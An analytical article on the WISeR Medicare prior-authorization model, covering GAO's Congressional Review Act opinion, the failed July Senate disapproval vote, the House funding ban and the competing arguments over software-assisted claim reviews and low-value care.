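HHS's weakest argument to GAO was that the notice was a guidance document and that the Act does not cover guidance. GAO had rejected the same claim from HHS in 2012, when the department issued a memorandum inviting states to seek waivers of some requirements in a cash-welfare programme. The Act's definition of a rule includes documents that interpret or implement law, whether or not they bind anyone. Congress had also cancelled guidance in 2018. Within the Trump administration, the Department of Transportation (2025) differed from HHS and said in a memorandum that the Act applies to actions that do not go through public notice and comment.

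HHS added that it had informally told some members' offices and committees about the model. GAO answered that informal notice does not satisfy the Act's reporting requirement.

Another objection was that HHS's models are voluntary and so alter nobody's rights without consent. The contractors, which CMS calls "model participants", did apply to take part, but the doctors and hospitals in the six states did not. GAO called the providers' participation "largely involuntary", since they could apparently choose only whether the review came before or after treatment. Few would previously have faced either kind of review for these services. In 2016 GAO had reported that less than 1% of Medicare claims were manually reviewed, before or after payment. In the notice establishing the model, CMS was only exploring exemptions for providers with good records, though it has since planned them.

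HHS's best argument was that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. In the notice, CMS said the model needs the same documents as before, only earlier. Some of GAO's past opinions support HHS. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes opinions in which GAO applied the procedural exception to rules that changed when an organisation had to submit material but not the criteria for judging it. The Administrative Procedure Act contains a similar exception, and the appeals court in Washington has held that a rule can be procedural under it even if it has a substantial impact.

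GAO replied that a change in procedure can substantially affect people if it could alter the outcome, even when the criteria stay the same. It had taken this view in August 2025 of another HHS policy that ended the department's general practice of seeking public comment on certain rules. That policy did not change the substance of any of those rules, but it removed the public's chance to influence them.

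GAO's reading fits the Congressional Review Act better than HHS's, although HHS had an arguable case on coverage. Unlike the Administrative Procedure Act, the Act expressly makes the exception depend on whether a rule substantially affects parties outside the agency. One of its sponsors, Representative McIntosh, said before it passed that the exception should cover only rules with a "truly minor, incidental effect" on them. WISeR also gives the prior authorization decision to companies with a financial interest in the outcome, so it does more than require paperwork earlier.

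### What the opinion does not decide

GAO concluded only that CMS had to submit the notice to Congress and the Comptroller General before it could take effect. GAO did not consider whether WISeR is good policy or whether Medicare may lawfully use artificial intelligence to review claims. It did not rule on whether section 1115A allows the waivers CMS made.

GAO also did not decide whether CMS should have asked for public comment before launching the model. The Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirement covers fewer actions than the Congressional Review Act does, so an agency can be required to send a rule to Congress even if it did not have to seek public comment on it.

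### Whether the model is "functioning illegally"

Some Democrats described the opinion much more strongly. A summary line in Senator Patty Murray's *Murray, Cantwell Introduce Resolution To Overturn A.I.-Driven Program That’s Overruling WA Doctors* says GAO "confirmed" that WISeR was "currently functioning illegally" in six states. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used the same line. Murray's press release later says, more accurately, that GAO concluded CMS was supposed to submit the model before it took effect. The House sponsors also used this narrower description in their announcement, Capitol Releases' *DelBene, Landsman Lead Fight to Overturn AI Program Delaying, Denying Care*.

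GAO did not call the model illegal, so it is wrong to say that GAO "confirmed" this, but the senators' inference has a basis in the Act. An agency must submit a rule before it can take effect. CMS started WISeR without submitting the notice, so if the notice is a rule, CMS did not meet a legal condition for putting it into effect. In 1998 GAO's General Counsel told Congress that rules published in the Federal Register were not effective unless agencies had filed them as the Act requires. On that view, WISeR lacked legal force when it began, and "illegally" is a defensible description of how CMS launched it. The reviews themselves, and the use of software in them, would not necessarily be unlawful if CMS had submitted the notice.

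The larger difficulty for opponents is enforcing the Act in court. Section 805 bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act. Most courts that have considered the question have read this to bar claims that an agency failed to submit a rule, though a federal trial court in Idaho disagreed in 2019. A hospital in Ohio whose claim CGS had denied would therefore probably lose a suit claiming that Congress never received the notice. Section 805 applies only to the Congressional Review Act, so a challenge under another law would depend on that law's terms.

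A September 2026 ruling may complicate this. Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the Environmental Protection Agency from sending Congress its past approvals of California's vehicle emissions standards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the court held that it could review an agency's decision to classify its action as a rule, but not the decision to submit that rule to Congress. Opponents of WISeR could try to apply this reasoning in reverse and ask a court to review HHS's decision to classify the notice as guidance. They would still have to persuade the court that it could act on HHS's failure to submit the notice to Congress, which most courts have refused to do in such cases.

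In practice, the opinion did not free providers from the model. On 8 July, the medical billing website HCC Buddy advised them in *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026) that the reviews would continue unless Congress acted. CMS could meet the reporting requirement by filing the form and a copy of the notice. A week later, the Senate refused to take up the resolution, which neither met that requirement nor amounted to approval of WISeR. Under the Act, no court or agency may infer anything about Congress's intent from its failure to cancel a rule.

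## The resolutions, the Senate vote and other attempts at repeal

Members of Congress began trying to stop WISeR before its contractors had reviewed any requests. In September 2025, Senators Ron Wyden, Kirsten Gillibrand and Richard Blumenthal led a call for the administration to halt it. In December, Wyden, Gillibrand and Patty Murray of Washington introduced a bill called the Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act, which would stop CMS from running the model. Wyden's office described both efforts in May 2026 in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Senate Democrats Take Action to Roll Back Trump AI Care Denial*.

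Neither effort could succeed without Republican help. The administration could ignore the senators' appeal. The Republican majority had to bring up the bill, which then needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. GAO's opinion in May 2026 let Democrats force a Senate vote, but they still needed Republican votes to win it.

### The May resolutions

On 19 May 2026, a week after GAO issued its opinion, Wyden introduced S.J. Res. 192 in the Senate, and Representatives Greg Landsman of Ohio and Suzan DelBene of Washington introduced H.J. Res. 187 in the House. Wyden had 20 co-sponsors, including both senators from Arizona, New Jersey and Washington. All were Democrats except Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with them. Landsman and DelBene, who each represent a WISeR state, were at first the only sponsors of the House version.

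The two resolutions share the same operative sentence, in which Congress "disapproves the rule submitted by" CMS. Because CMS had never submitted the notice, the sponsors added a parenthetical citation to GAO's opinion. The text contains nothing else, so the sponsors could not use it to set a fixed fee for contractors, for example, or to order CMS to reopen denied claims.

The House resolution, *H. J. Res. 187* (2026), went to two committees that share responsibility for Medicare, Ways and Means and Energy and Commerce. Republicans led both and had no deadline to act on it. House members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, more than the Democrats had. Neither committee has publicly taken up the resolution, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

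### Why the Senate voted on a second resolution

On 9 June, after the Act's 20-day wait, 31 senators, one more than needed, petitioned to take S.J. Res. 192 out of committee. Again, none of them were Republicans. Fourteen had not originally sponsored the resolution, including Angus King of Maine, the Senate's other independent.

The petition named the wrong committee. In the Congressional Record (2026) for that day, the senators direct "the Senate Committee on Finance" to give up the resolution, but the U.S. Senate's official text shows that it had gone to the Judiciary Committee. The Finance Committee would have been the natural place for it, since that committee handles Medicare in the Senate and Wyden is its senior Democrat. The Senate discharged the Judiciary Committee anyway and put the resolution on its calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor.

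Two weeks later, on 24 June, Wyden introduced S.J. Res. 198, which has the same title. This one did go to the Finance Committee, and it reached the calendar the same day, according to Legilist's *SJRES 198*, a copy of the official legislative history. Democrats probably used a second petition. They would not have had to wait another 20 days, because that period runs from Congress's receipt of the rule, not from each resolution's introduction.

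The most likely reason for starting again is that the June petition was addressed to the wrong committee. The Act allows a petition to discharge the committee that has the resolution, so an opponent could have argued that S.J. Res. 192 had never properly left committee and had lost its protection against a filibuster. Wyden did not explain the change when he called up the new resolution. Starting again did little harm to the Democrats' effort, since the period for introducing resolutions was still open. The Congressional Record lists 19 co-sponsors for S.J. Res. 198 on its first day, all of whom had sponsored the earlier version, and two more senators had joined by 14 July.

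### The vote on 16 July

On 16 July Wyden moved that the Senate take up S.J. Res. 198. Before the vote, Wyden and Murray spoke in favour, and Mike Crapo of Idaho, the Republican chair of the Finance Committee, spoke against.

The motion failed 46 to 50. All 44 Democrats present and both independents voted for it, and all 50 Republicans present voted against. Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who sometimes break with their party, did not this time. Olsen (2026) described it as a party-line vote in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

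Absences did not change the result. Chris Murphy of Connecticut, the only Democrat absent, had signed the June petition. Three Republicans were also absent. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi would have voted no, according to an announcement in the Congressional Record. It lists no position for the third, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky. If Murphy had voted yes, a full Senate would have rejected the motion by either 47 to 53 or 48 to 52. Among the senators who did vote, the Democrats needed three Republicans to change sides.

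The most obvious candidates were the Republicans whose own constituents were subject to the reviews. The U.S. Senate's roll call shows that party mattered more than geography:

| State | Senators | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Gallego, Kelly (Democrats) | Yes |
| New Jersey | Booker, Kim (Democrats) | Yes |
| Washington | Cantwell, Murray (Democrats) | Yes |
| Ohio | Husted, Moreno (Republicans) | No |
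| Oklahoma | Armstrong, Lankford (Republicans) | No |
| Texas | Cornyn, Cruz (Republicans) | No |

Legilist lists no further action on the resolution after 16 July.

### The House committee's vote to cut off funding

On 9 June, five weeks before the Senate vote, the House Appropriations Committee amended the spending bill for the health, labour and education departments for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The amendment would stop CMS spending money on WISeR or on any other model that would bring prior authorization into traditional Medicare. Republicans on the committee did not contest it.

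LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, calls the vote unanimous in *House Appropriations Committee Votes to End WISeR Model* (2026). Becker's *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot* reports a voice vote, in which members call out together and the chair judges which side has won. Both can be right if nobody called out "no". A voice vote does not record names, so it is impossible to count how many Republicans actively wanted the ban and how many merely let it pass.

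The Republicans' acquiescence still has some significance, because they had a majority on the committee and could have defeated the amendment. Members were also willing to demand recorded votes that day. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) lists the first, in which the committee voted 32 to 29 to reject an amendment on federal grants from Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, its senior Democrat.

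The committee also asked CMS to report to Congress in fiscal 2028 on the model's impact and on how it had chosen the six states. In explanatory language quoted by Becker's, the committee said any such proposal should face "robust congressional oversight" and an open evaluation of its effects on patients, providers and costs. Members who objected to how CMS had introduced the model, but not to prior authorization in principle, could support this position.

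Accounts differ on which funds the ban covers. The American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI, 2026) describes it as covering health department money in the fiscal 2027 bill. Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* quotes broader wording, which covers funds "in this Act or any other Act". The Innovation Center does not depend on the annual bills, because the 2010 law that created it also gave it $10 billion for each decade. Under the narrower version, CMS might have been able to keep WISeR going with that money. The quoted text is better evidence than a summary, and it would stop CMS from using that money for WISeR.

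A funding ban differs from a disapproval resolution in other ways too. It normally lasts one fiscal year, so Congress has to renew it. It would stop CMS from running the model but would not cancel the notice or treat WISeR as though it had never taken effect, so a claim that a MAC had already denied would probably stay denied. But the committee's version covers any new model with prior authorization in traditional Medicare, while the Congressional Review Act would block only a rule in "substantially the same form".

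### Why the ban has not become law

The committee had already approved a similar amendment in September 2025. That amendment was to the fiscal 2026 bill, *H. R. 5304* (2025), which the committee sent to the full House on 11 September. Congress left the ban out of the final law.

The 2026 amendment stalled along with the appropriations bill that contained it. The bill would have cut the health department's budget by 4%, according to ACOI. The House Appropriations Committee approved it by 34 votes to 28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). *News from the Hill* (2026), from the Association for Clinical and Translational Science (ACTS), says the vote followed party lines, so Democrats on the committee opposed a bill containing the ban they wanted. ACTS was already doubtful in June about the bill's chances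 on the House floor.

The government has since been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Stopgaps generally carry forward the previous year's terms, and the previous year's law did not include the ban, so CMS can keep paying for the model.

### Two votes, two results

The committee and Senate votes were cast by different members, in different chambers, on different questions. The committee vote therefore does not establish that Republicans privately opposed WISeR and backed it in the Senate only out of loyalty, though some may have.

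The House amendment carried little political risk because individual votes were not recorded and party leaders could drop the ban in later negotiations, as they had the year before. The Senate motion put a Trump administration policy to a recorded vote less than four months before the midterm elections. When Wyden introduced the first resolution, he said openly that forcing a vote would show voters that Democrats were "on the side of seniors" while Republicans wanted to import insurers' worst abuses. A Republican with doubts about WISeR would have had to publicly endorse that contrast to vote for the motion.

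The resolution before the Senate also had greater legal consequences than a one-year funding ban, because it would restrict what CMS can do later. A Republican who wanted CMS to pause the model, or to try it again with different payments, could support the ban and still reasonably hesitate over the resolution. Crapo objected to ending the test early. The committee vote is good evidence that House Republicans would accept a ban as part of a larger deal, but weak evidence that Republican senators would vote for one on its own.

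### What could still end the model

A spending bill remains the most promising route. To block a WISeR ban inside one, Trump would have to veto funding for several departments, a much harder choice than vetoing a separate bill. The ban has also won Republican acceptance in the House before. But spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can write one alone, and negotiators can trade the ban away for something they want more.

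If Congress passes a full-year bill before 3 January, the outgoing Republican majorities will decide its contents. Another short stopgap would leave that decision to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. Democrats could also put a ban in the fiscal 2028 bill, but that year does not begin until October 2027, when the model will have been running for 21 months.

An ordinary bill would be more durable. The Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act will lapse with this Congress, but its sponsors can introduce it again, and in January their party will decide which bills reach the floor. A bill could also be more precise than the Congressional Review Act allows. It could, for instance, keep the reviews of skin substitutes and end the rest, or forbid paying reviewers a share of savings. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats had 46 in July. If Trump vetoed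 it, an override would take two-thirds of the House and, with all 100 senators voting, 67 votes in the Senate.

A new disapproval resolution would avoid the 60-vote requirement, and Democrats could probably get one to the president's desk if they controlled both houses. But they would have difficulty finding a rule to disapprove. The Act gives a new Congress another chance to disapprove rules that the previous Congress received in the last 60 Senate session days or House legislative days of its final session. In recent election years, that period has begun between June and August, so the WISeR notice, which the Senate treated as received on 14 May, probably came too early.

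CMS could change that by formally submitting the notice. The parliamentarians would then have to decide whether the submission started new deadlines, given that the Senate had already acted as if it had received the rule. CMS has little reason to submit it. Doing so would fix the legal defect that GAO found, but courts are unlikely to enforce the submission requirement, and a Democratic Congress might get another fast vote.

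An expansion would give opponents a clearer opportunity to challenge WISeR. If CMS published a new notice adding services or states, senators could ask GAO whether that notice was also a rule. Last time they waited almost five months for an answer. A successful resolution against the new notice would cancel the additions but leave the original model in place. A nationwide expansion would be harder for CMS to do quietly, because section 1115A requires formal rulemaking for it and CMS would have to send the resulting rule to Congress. Trump could also veto any of these resolutions.

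CMS can also end WISeR without Congress. Once testing has begun, Section 1115A requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to end or change a model unless the Secretary expects it to save money without reducing quality, improve quality without raising spending, or do both. Medicare's chief actuary must certify the expected effect on spending. The law therefore makes evidence about patients relevant to the decision, but the department that launched the model judges quality. The same section bars courts from reviewing a decision to end or modify a model.

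Democrats will be better able to influence that decision from January. In June they wrote to CMS for more data on the model (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), but they were in the minority and could not compel an answer. As committee chairs they will be able to call CMS officials and contractors to hearings and subpoena their records. Wyden is in line to lead the Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare and would handle any new bill to end WISeR.

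## The case for overturning the model

Wyden and Murray set out the case for repeal on the Senate floor before the July vote. With the arguments that the House sponsors and medical groups have added, it rests on five premises:

- People paid for Medicare throughout their working lives, and many chose the traditional programme partly because it rarely requires advance approval.
- Medicare Advantage shows that prior authorization blocks care that insurers should pay for.
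- A company that earns more when Medicare pays less should not judge whether treatment is necessary.
- Most of the people kept waiting are in pain, and the wait harms them.
- CMS made the change without first asking for public comment.

The sponsors conclude that Congress should end the model. Some of these premises would also support a milder remedy, and several medical groups that object to WISeR have asked for one.

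### The promise of traditional Medicare

Murray told the Senate that older Americans had earned their coverage by paying taxes throughout their careers, and that WISeR breaks a promise to them. According to the Congressional Record, Wyden said people chose traditional Medicare "precisely because" they did not want the headaches of dealing with an insurance company. On this view, the model is unfair to patients even if reviews are quick and accurate, because CMS changed the terms after they had chosen. Patients in the six states cannot opt out, and the Senate Finance Committee background paper calls the model "effectively mandatory" for them.

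Neither senator said how many people choose traditional Medicare for this reason. The promise also always had conditions, since Medicare has always refused to pay for care that fails its criteria. Patients have lost the near certainty that Medicare would pay without examining their records. Murray exaggerated the change when she said WISeR had brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare "for the first time ever", but the requirement is new for someone who needs a steroid injection in the spine.

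Murray also said the administration was trying to privatise Medicare. But private companies already processed traditional Medicare's claims, and WISeR does not move anyone into a private plan. DelBene's warning about a back door is easier to defend because it concerns a larger version of the model. In a speech after the vote, published by her office, Senator Maria Cantwell said about 1.1 million people nationally received the services now under review. That is roughly five times KFF's count for the six states.

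### What the Medicare Advantage figures show

Wyden's main evidence came from Medicare Advantage. He said its insurers refused more than 4 million prior authorization requests in 2024, that patients or doctors appealed only one in ten of those refusals, and that eight in ten appeals succeeded. He concluded that insurers were using prior authorization to refuse legitimate care and discourage people from pursuing it.

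Wyden's numbers match those in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers must report to CMS. KFF also gives figures for the older prior authorization programmes in traditional Medicare, which he did not mention.

| | Medicare Advantage | Traditional Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided, 2024 | 52.8 million | 628,243 |
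| Requests per person, 2024 | 1.7 | about 0.02 |
| Share refused, 2024 | 7.7% | 22.9% |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% (2024) | 6.4% (2022) |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80.7% (2024) | 28.7% (2022) |

The Medicare Advantage figures include partial refusals and partial successes. For example, an insurer that approved 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions would have issued a partial refusal.

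The 80.7% success rate covers only the refusals that someone appealed, about 470,000 out of 4.1 million. Insurers reversed roughly 380,000 of those appealed at least in part, or about 9% of all refusals. The data do not show how many of the other 3.6 million would have been upheld on appeal.

Appealed denials may well be stronger cases than those that aren't appealed. A doctor has more reason to appeal when the patient clearly meets the criteria, or when the only problem is a missing document. As KFF points out, a successful appeal can mean the first request lacked paperwork, so the insurer may have been right to refuse it on the evidence it had. The patient still waited, but better forms might have prevented the delay.

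People with good cases also give up. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that appeals are especially hard for older people, who may have to deal with difficult documents while ill. Rural practices often lack the staff to help them. So although the success rate could be much lower than 80% if the unappealed refusals were appealed, it is unlikely to be close to zero.

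Success rates also vary greatly by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. These insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and 95% of the appeals succeeded. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and was concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

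Appeals succeeded much less often for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives success rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where the rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers.

House Democrats wrongly stated in their June letter to CMS (Office of Congresswoman Suzan DelBene, 2026) that 95% of refused requests for care after a hospital stay were overturned. The figure covers only appealed refusals for skilled nursing. The letter also cites the inspector general's 2022 finding that Medicare Advantage plans refused services that met Medicare's coverage rules. That finding is better evidence for their argument because the inspector general checked refusals against the rules.

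What this predicts for WISeR is less clear. CMS does not collect the Medicare Advantage figures by type of service, so we cannot tell from them how often insurers wrongly refuse spinal injections or bladder stimulators. The older programmes in traditional Medicare refuse a larger share of requests than private plans do, but far fewer appeals against their refusals succeed. These programmes may be the closer comparison because, like WISeR, they cover a short list of services that CMS singled out for review.

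Unlike Medicare Advantage members, WISeR patients cannot appeal a refused request before treatment, as the American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model* (2025) points out. Resubmitting a WISeR request should fix missing paperwork, but the contractor that refused the request also reviews the resubmission.

### Contractors' pay and patients in pain

Murray objected that contractors receive a percentage of the cost of the care they refuse. With that business model, she said, "denials are what seniors are going to get".

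The American Hospital Association made the argument more carefully before the launch, saying that CMS's audits might catch only the most egregious refusals and leave borderline cases exposed to the contractor's financial interest. Even without bad faith, a company that decided close cases against the patient slightly more often would earn more and could still pass an audit. CMS does withhold payment for a case that the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson, but few patients are likely to reach an appeal if they have to be treated first.

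Opponents also emphasise which patients have to wait. Wyden listed knee operations, nerve stimulators, steroid injections and neck fusions, and said older people rely on such care to stay mobile and free of pain. Murray described a constituent, Joanne, who waited six weeks for approval of an injection for a herniated disc. The Senate Finance Committee paper says the patients facing delays are overwhelmingly seeking treatment for chronic pain or incontinence.

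DelBene also argues that delay costs Medicare money. In an exchange with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., reproduced by Capitol Releases, she said it was "more expensive for us" when patients like Joanne went without care. She supported this with patients' stories, which can show that waiting was painful but not what it cost Medicare overall. She also assumes that the delayed treatments would mostly have worked, and CMS doubts that some of them do.

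### A change without public comment

In July 2025 the American Medical Association told CMS that WISeR failed to meet the legal requirements for notice and comment, according to the AMA's *July 25, 2025: National Advocacy Update*. In November 2025, 33 physician organisations complained in a letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee that CMS had not involved them in developing the model, although their members would have to follow it. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons published the letter (AANS, 2025).

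In a statement, the AANS and its partners in the Surgical Coalition also argued that Medicare has no general authority to use prior authorization in the traditional programme. They reasoned that if it did, Congress would not have needed to pass a specific provision allowing prior authorization for medical equipment. Because CMS waived that provision for WISeR, the groups would have to show that the waiver went too far.

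The lack of public comment is a good reason to make CMS start again, but a weaker reason to end the model permanently. CMS could propose the same reviews, respond to the comments and then adopt the reviews unchanged. That would meet the procedural objection, but patients would still need approval.

### Which remedy fits which objection

Repeal is the natural remedy for someone who objects to prior authorization itself. Representatives Mark Pocan and Jan Schakowsky took this position in September 2025, when they introduced a resolution condemning its use in traditional Medicare. Pocan predicted that the requirement "will kill seniors" (Office of Congressman Mark Pocan, *Pocan, Schakowsky Introduce Resolution Condemning Prior Authorization Use in Medicare*, 2025). No change to the software or the contractors' pay would satisfy this objection. The same objection would also apply, though, to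 the older reviews of wheelchairs and ambulance rides, which the disapproval resolutions would leave in place.

The American College of Physicians (2025), which represents 161,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, accepted in its letter to CMS that prior authorization can limit expensive care of little value, but asked CMS to use it selectively and drop it where strong evidence is lacking. Wyden suggested reducing waste another way, by changing what Medicare pays for a service, as it had done with skin substitutes.

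Democrats often mention artificial intelligence in their speeches, but the leading sponsors do not reject it outright. Murray said it can make things more efficient. Cantwell complained in *A.I.-Driven Program Blocking WA Seniors From Pain Relief Will Continue* (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2026) that WISeR puts a "black box computer algorithm" into decisions that belong to doctor and patient. The American College of Physicians also worried about bias and about systems that misread a record because of its formatting.

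CMS requires a clinician to review every refusal, but the American Hospital Association doubts that this is enough, because it says such reviews at insurers are often "little more than a check-the-box exercise". It wants CMS to record how long clinicians spend on each refusal the software proposes and how often they overrule the software. Those records would be more useful than a ban on the software, because a ban would leave the review requirement and the contractors' pay unchanged and could slow approvals.

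Critics who object mainly to how the contractors are paid want a fixed fee. That would remove the contractors' direct reward for refusing care, but it would not shorten the forms or guarantee faster decisions.

### Who wants repeal and who would accept changes

The Washington State Medical Association endorsed the Seniors Deserve SMARTER Care Act as a bill to repeal the model "in its entirety", and later backed the disapproval resolution. The bill would also rule out "any substantially similar model". The state's hospital association, National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen also endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Patty Murray's *Murray, Wyden, Gillibrand Lead Democrats in New Bill*. Members of the Coalition to Preserve Rehabilitation (2026), an alliance of more than 50 patient, clinician and membership groups, announced their support in January.

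Many national medical organisations asked for changes instead. The American Hospital Association said WISeR could be "a useful tool", and the 33 physician organisations wanted CMS to delay and redesign it. Three of the 33, including the American Osteopathic Association, also endorsed the repeal bill. The table lists the main terms critics proposed.

| Critic | Contractor pay | Oversight of reviews | Timing and scope |
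|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association, October 2025 | Flat fee | Appeals before treatment; records of clinicians' work; quarterly results | Delay of at least six months; no new services or states until a full evaluation |
| 33 physician organisations (AANS), November 2025 | Fixed fee or another balanced arrangement | Published algorithms and criteria; binding approvals; penalties for excessive refusals | Delay until at least January 2027 |
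| American College of Physicians, July 2025 | Caution about rewards for refusals | Clear evidence that the technology works | Postponement; voluntary participation during evaluation |
| AMA, July 2025 | Reformed incentives | Strong data protection; clear guidance | Pause; voluntary participation |

CMS has since met some of these requests in part. The physician organisations had wanted doctors with good records to be exempt from the outset, but CMS planned to introduce exemptions later. It did not grant the delay, and it still tied contractors' pay to savings. All four sets of terms predate the launch, so they show what these groups would have accepted then. Experience of the model may have hardened some of their views.

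Cantwell moved from asking for changes to seeking repeal within weeks. She wrote to Kennedy on 23 April 2026 asking for six commitments (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2026). They included answers within 72 hours, or 24 for urgent requests, and human-written explanations for refusals. She also wanted CMS to publish the number of refusals and the contractors' earnings, and to report the results to Congress before any expansion. In May she helped lead the Senate resolution.

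Her 72-hour limit largely repeated CMS's existing three-day rule, which hospitals in her state said the contractor was missing. She also wanted to bar contractors from refusing care once the patient's medical team had documented that it had ruled out reasonable alternatives. This would have changed the model far more, because it could have required contractors to approve treatments that did not meet Medicare's criteria and would have given the treating doctor much of the final say.

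## The case for keeping the model

Cantwell's proposal would have given the treating doctor much of the final say. Supporters of WISeR start from the fact that traditional Medicare pays that doctor more for providing more care. The model's main defenders are CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz and Abe Sutton, who led the Innovation Center when CMS announced WISeR. In Congress, Mike Crapo defended it in a floor speech before the July vote.

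Supporters of the model argue that paying for each service rewards volume, so Medicare buys care that does little for patients and sometimes harms them. They say that checking this care before paying for it works better than trying to recover the money afterwards, and that patients lose nothing they were entitled to because the coverage rules stay the same. They also argue that Congress should let CMS finish its limited trial in six states, since nobody can know in advance how well technology companies will do the checking.

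### Paying for volume

The first premise is the least disputed. According to the Congressional Record, Crapo said both parties had spent years trying to change Medicare's incentives, yet its payment system still relied heavily on "the volume of services provided". The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC, 2026) also wrote in its June report to Congress that fee-for-service rewards providers who give more care than patients may need, which can raise costs for both patients and Medicare.

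One of its commissioners, the physician Thomas Diller, has gone further, arguing that fee-for-service has driven up Medicare's costs and that managed care holds them down (Medical Economics, 2026). Diller also cited an estimate that about 30% of health spending does nothing for patients. But that figure includes excess administration, and prior authorization adds to administration.

An operation can be necessary even when the doctor has an incentive to do more. Crapo allowed for this by distinguishing "well-meaning clinicians", who struggle with opaque coverage rules, from "malicious actors", who exploit them. In his view, WISeR helps honest doctors too, because they learn whether Medicare is likely to pay.

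### How much low-value care costs

When CMS announced WISeR, it publicised a figure of $5.8 billion, the top of MedPAC's range for low-value spending in 2022. The bottom of the range was $1.9 billion, according to CMS's call for applicants. MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026) gives almost the same range for 2023, $2.0 billion to $5.9 billion.

MedPAC searched all traditional Medicare claims from 2023 for 31 kinds of low-value care that researchers had identified from the medical literature and expert lists. Each kind has a broad definition, which catches more unnecessary care but also includes some appropriate care, and a narrow one, which includes less appropriate care but misses more unnecessary care. That year, 37% of people in traditional Medicare received at least one of these services under the broad definitions, and 23% did under the narrow ones.

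Three of the 31 closely resemble services that WISeR contractors review.

| Low-value care, 2023 | Spending, broad definition | Spending, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal injections for low back pain | $1,293 million | $478 million |
| Bone cement injections for fractures caused by osteoporosis | $308 million | $303 million |
| Keyhole surgery for knee arthritis | $136 million | $21 million |
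| All 31 kinds | $5,929 million | $1,990 million |

Together the three account for 29% of the total on the broad definitions and 40% on the narrow ones, so CMS chose some of the expensive problems. However, MedPAC's category of spinal injections may include types that WISeR does not cover. These figures are national, and the six states have about a fifth of the people in traditional Medicare. If low-value care is spread evenly, the six states' share of spending on the three would be very roughly $150 million to $340 million a year. Most low-value care by volume is cheap scans, tests and cancer screening, which WISeR does not cover.

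MedPAC thinks its totals are probably too low because they exclude many kinds of low-value care and the follow-up tests and procedures that an unnecessary service can lead to.

The gap between the two estimates helps the supporters' case. Estimated spending on low-value knee surgery is more than six times higher under the broad definition than under the narrow one, largely because a claim contains too little clinical detail to show whether the patient needed the operation. A reviewer who reads the medical record has a better chance of judging whether the surgery was needed.

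Supporters also argue that low-value care hurts people. Sutton said in the CMS launch announcement that such services can cause "physical harm and psychological stress".

### Checking before Medicare pays

The best reason to review care in advance is to spare patients operations they do not need. If Medicare discovers later that an operation was unnecessary, it may get its money back, but the patient has already had the operation. This reason applies only to prior authorization, because pre-payment review takes place after the care is given.

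In its call for applicants, CMS cited a study that linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients to treatment by providers whom prosecutors later pursued for fraud or abuse. The study suggests that fraud can harm patients as well as cost money, though it covers an extreme group of providers and is little guide to the risks of seeing an ordinary pain specialist.

Crapo called the alternative a "detect and prevent strategy". But prior authorization has limits as a defence against fraud, because contractors review records that providers send them, and a dishonest provider can invent both a wound and the notes describing it. Reviews should be better at catching doctors who skip simpler treatments or order more than the coverage rules allow.

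### The rise in spending on skin substitutes

Crapo's main example was skin substitutes, wound products that Medicare pays for by the square centimetre. Its spending on them rose from $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. The 2024 total is far more than MedPAC's highest estimate of spending on all 31 kinds of low-value care on its list, which does not include skin substitutes.

*Medicare Part B Payment Trends for Skin Substitutes Raise Major Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines the increase in payments for skin substitutes used outside hospitals and similar institutions. In those settings, Medicare treated the products like prescription drugs and paid 106% of their average sales price. For a new product with no sales data, Medicare usually based payment on the list price or invoices, which could be far higher than what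 the doctor had paid. The doctor kept the difference, known as the spread.

Medicare's payments also lagged average prices by two quarters, and manufacturers could exploit the delay. In late 2023 Medicare's payment for one product fell from about $1,350 to about $1,000 per square centimetre. The manufacturer cut its price by almost half at the same time, so doctors made more on each square centimetre than before. Medicare's spending on that product peaked at $534 million in a single quarter and then fell to $2 million as doctors switched to newer products.

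Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, the number of patients receiving skin substitutes rose by 53% and the amount of material used rose by 83%. The average payment per unit rose by 153%, so price contributed more to the growth in spending than use did.

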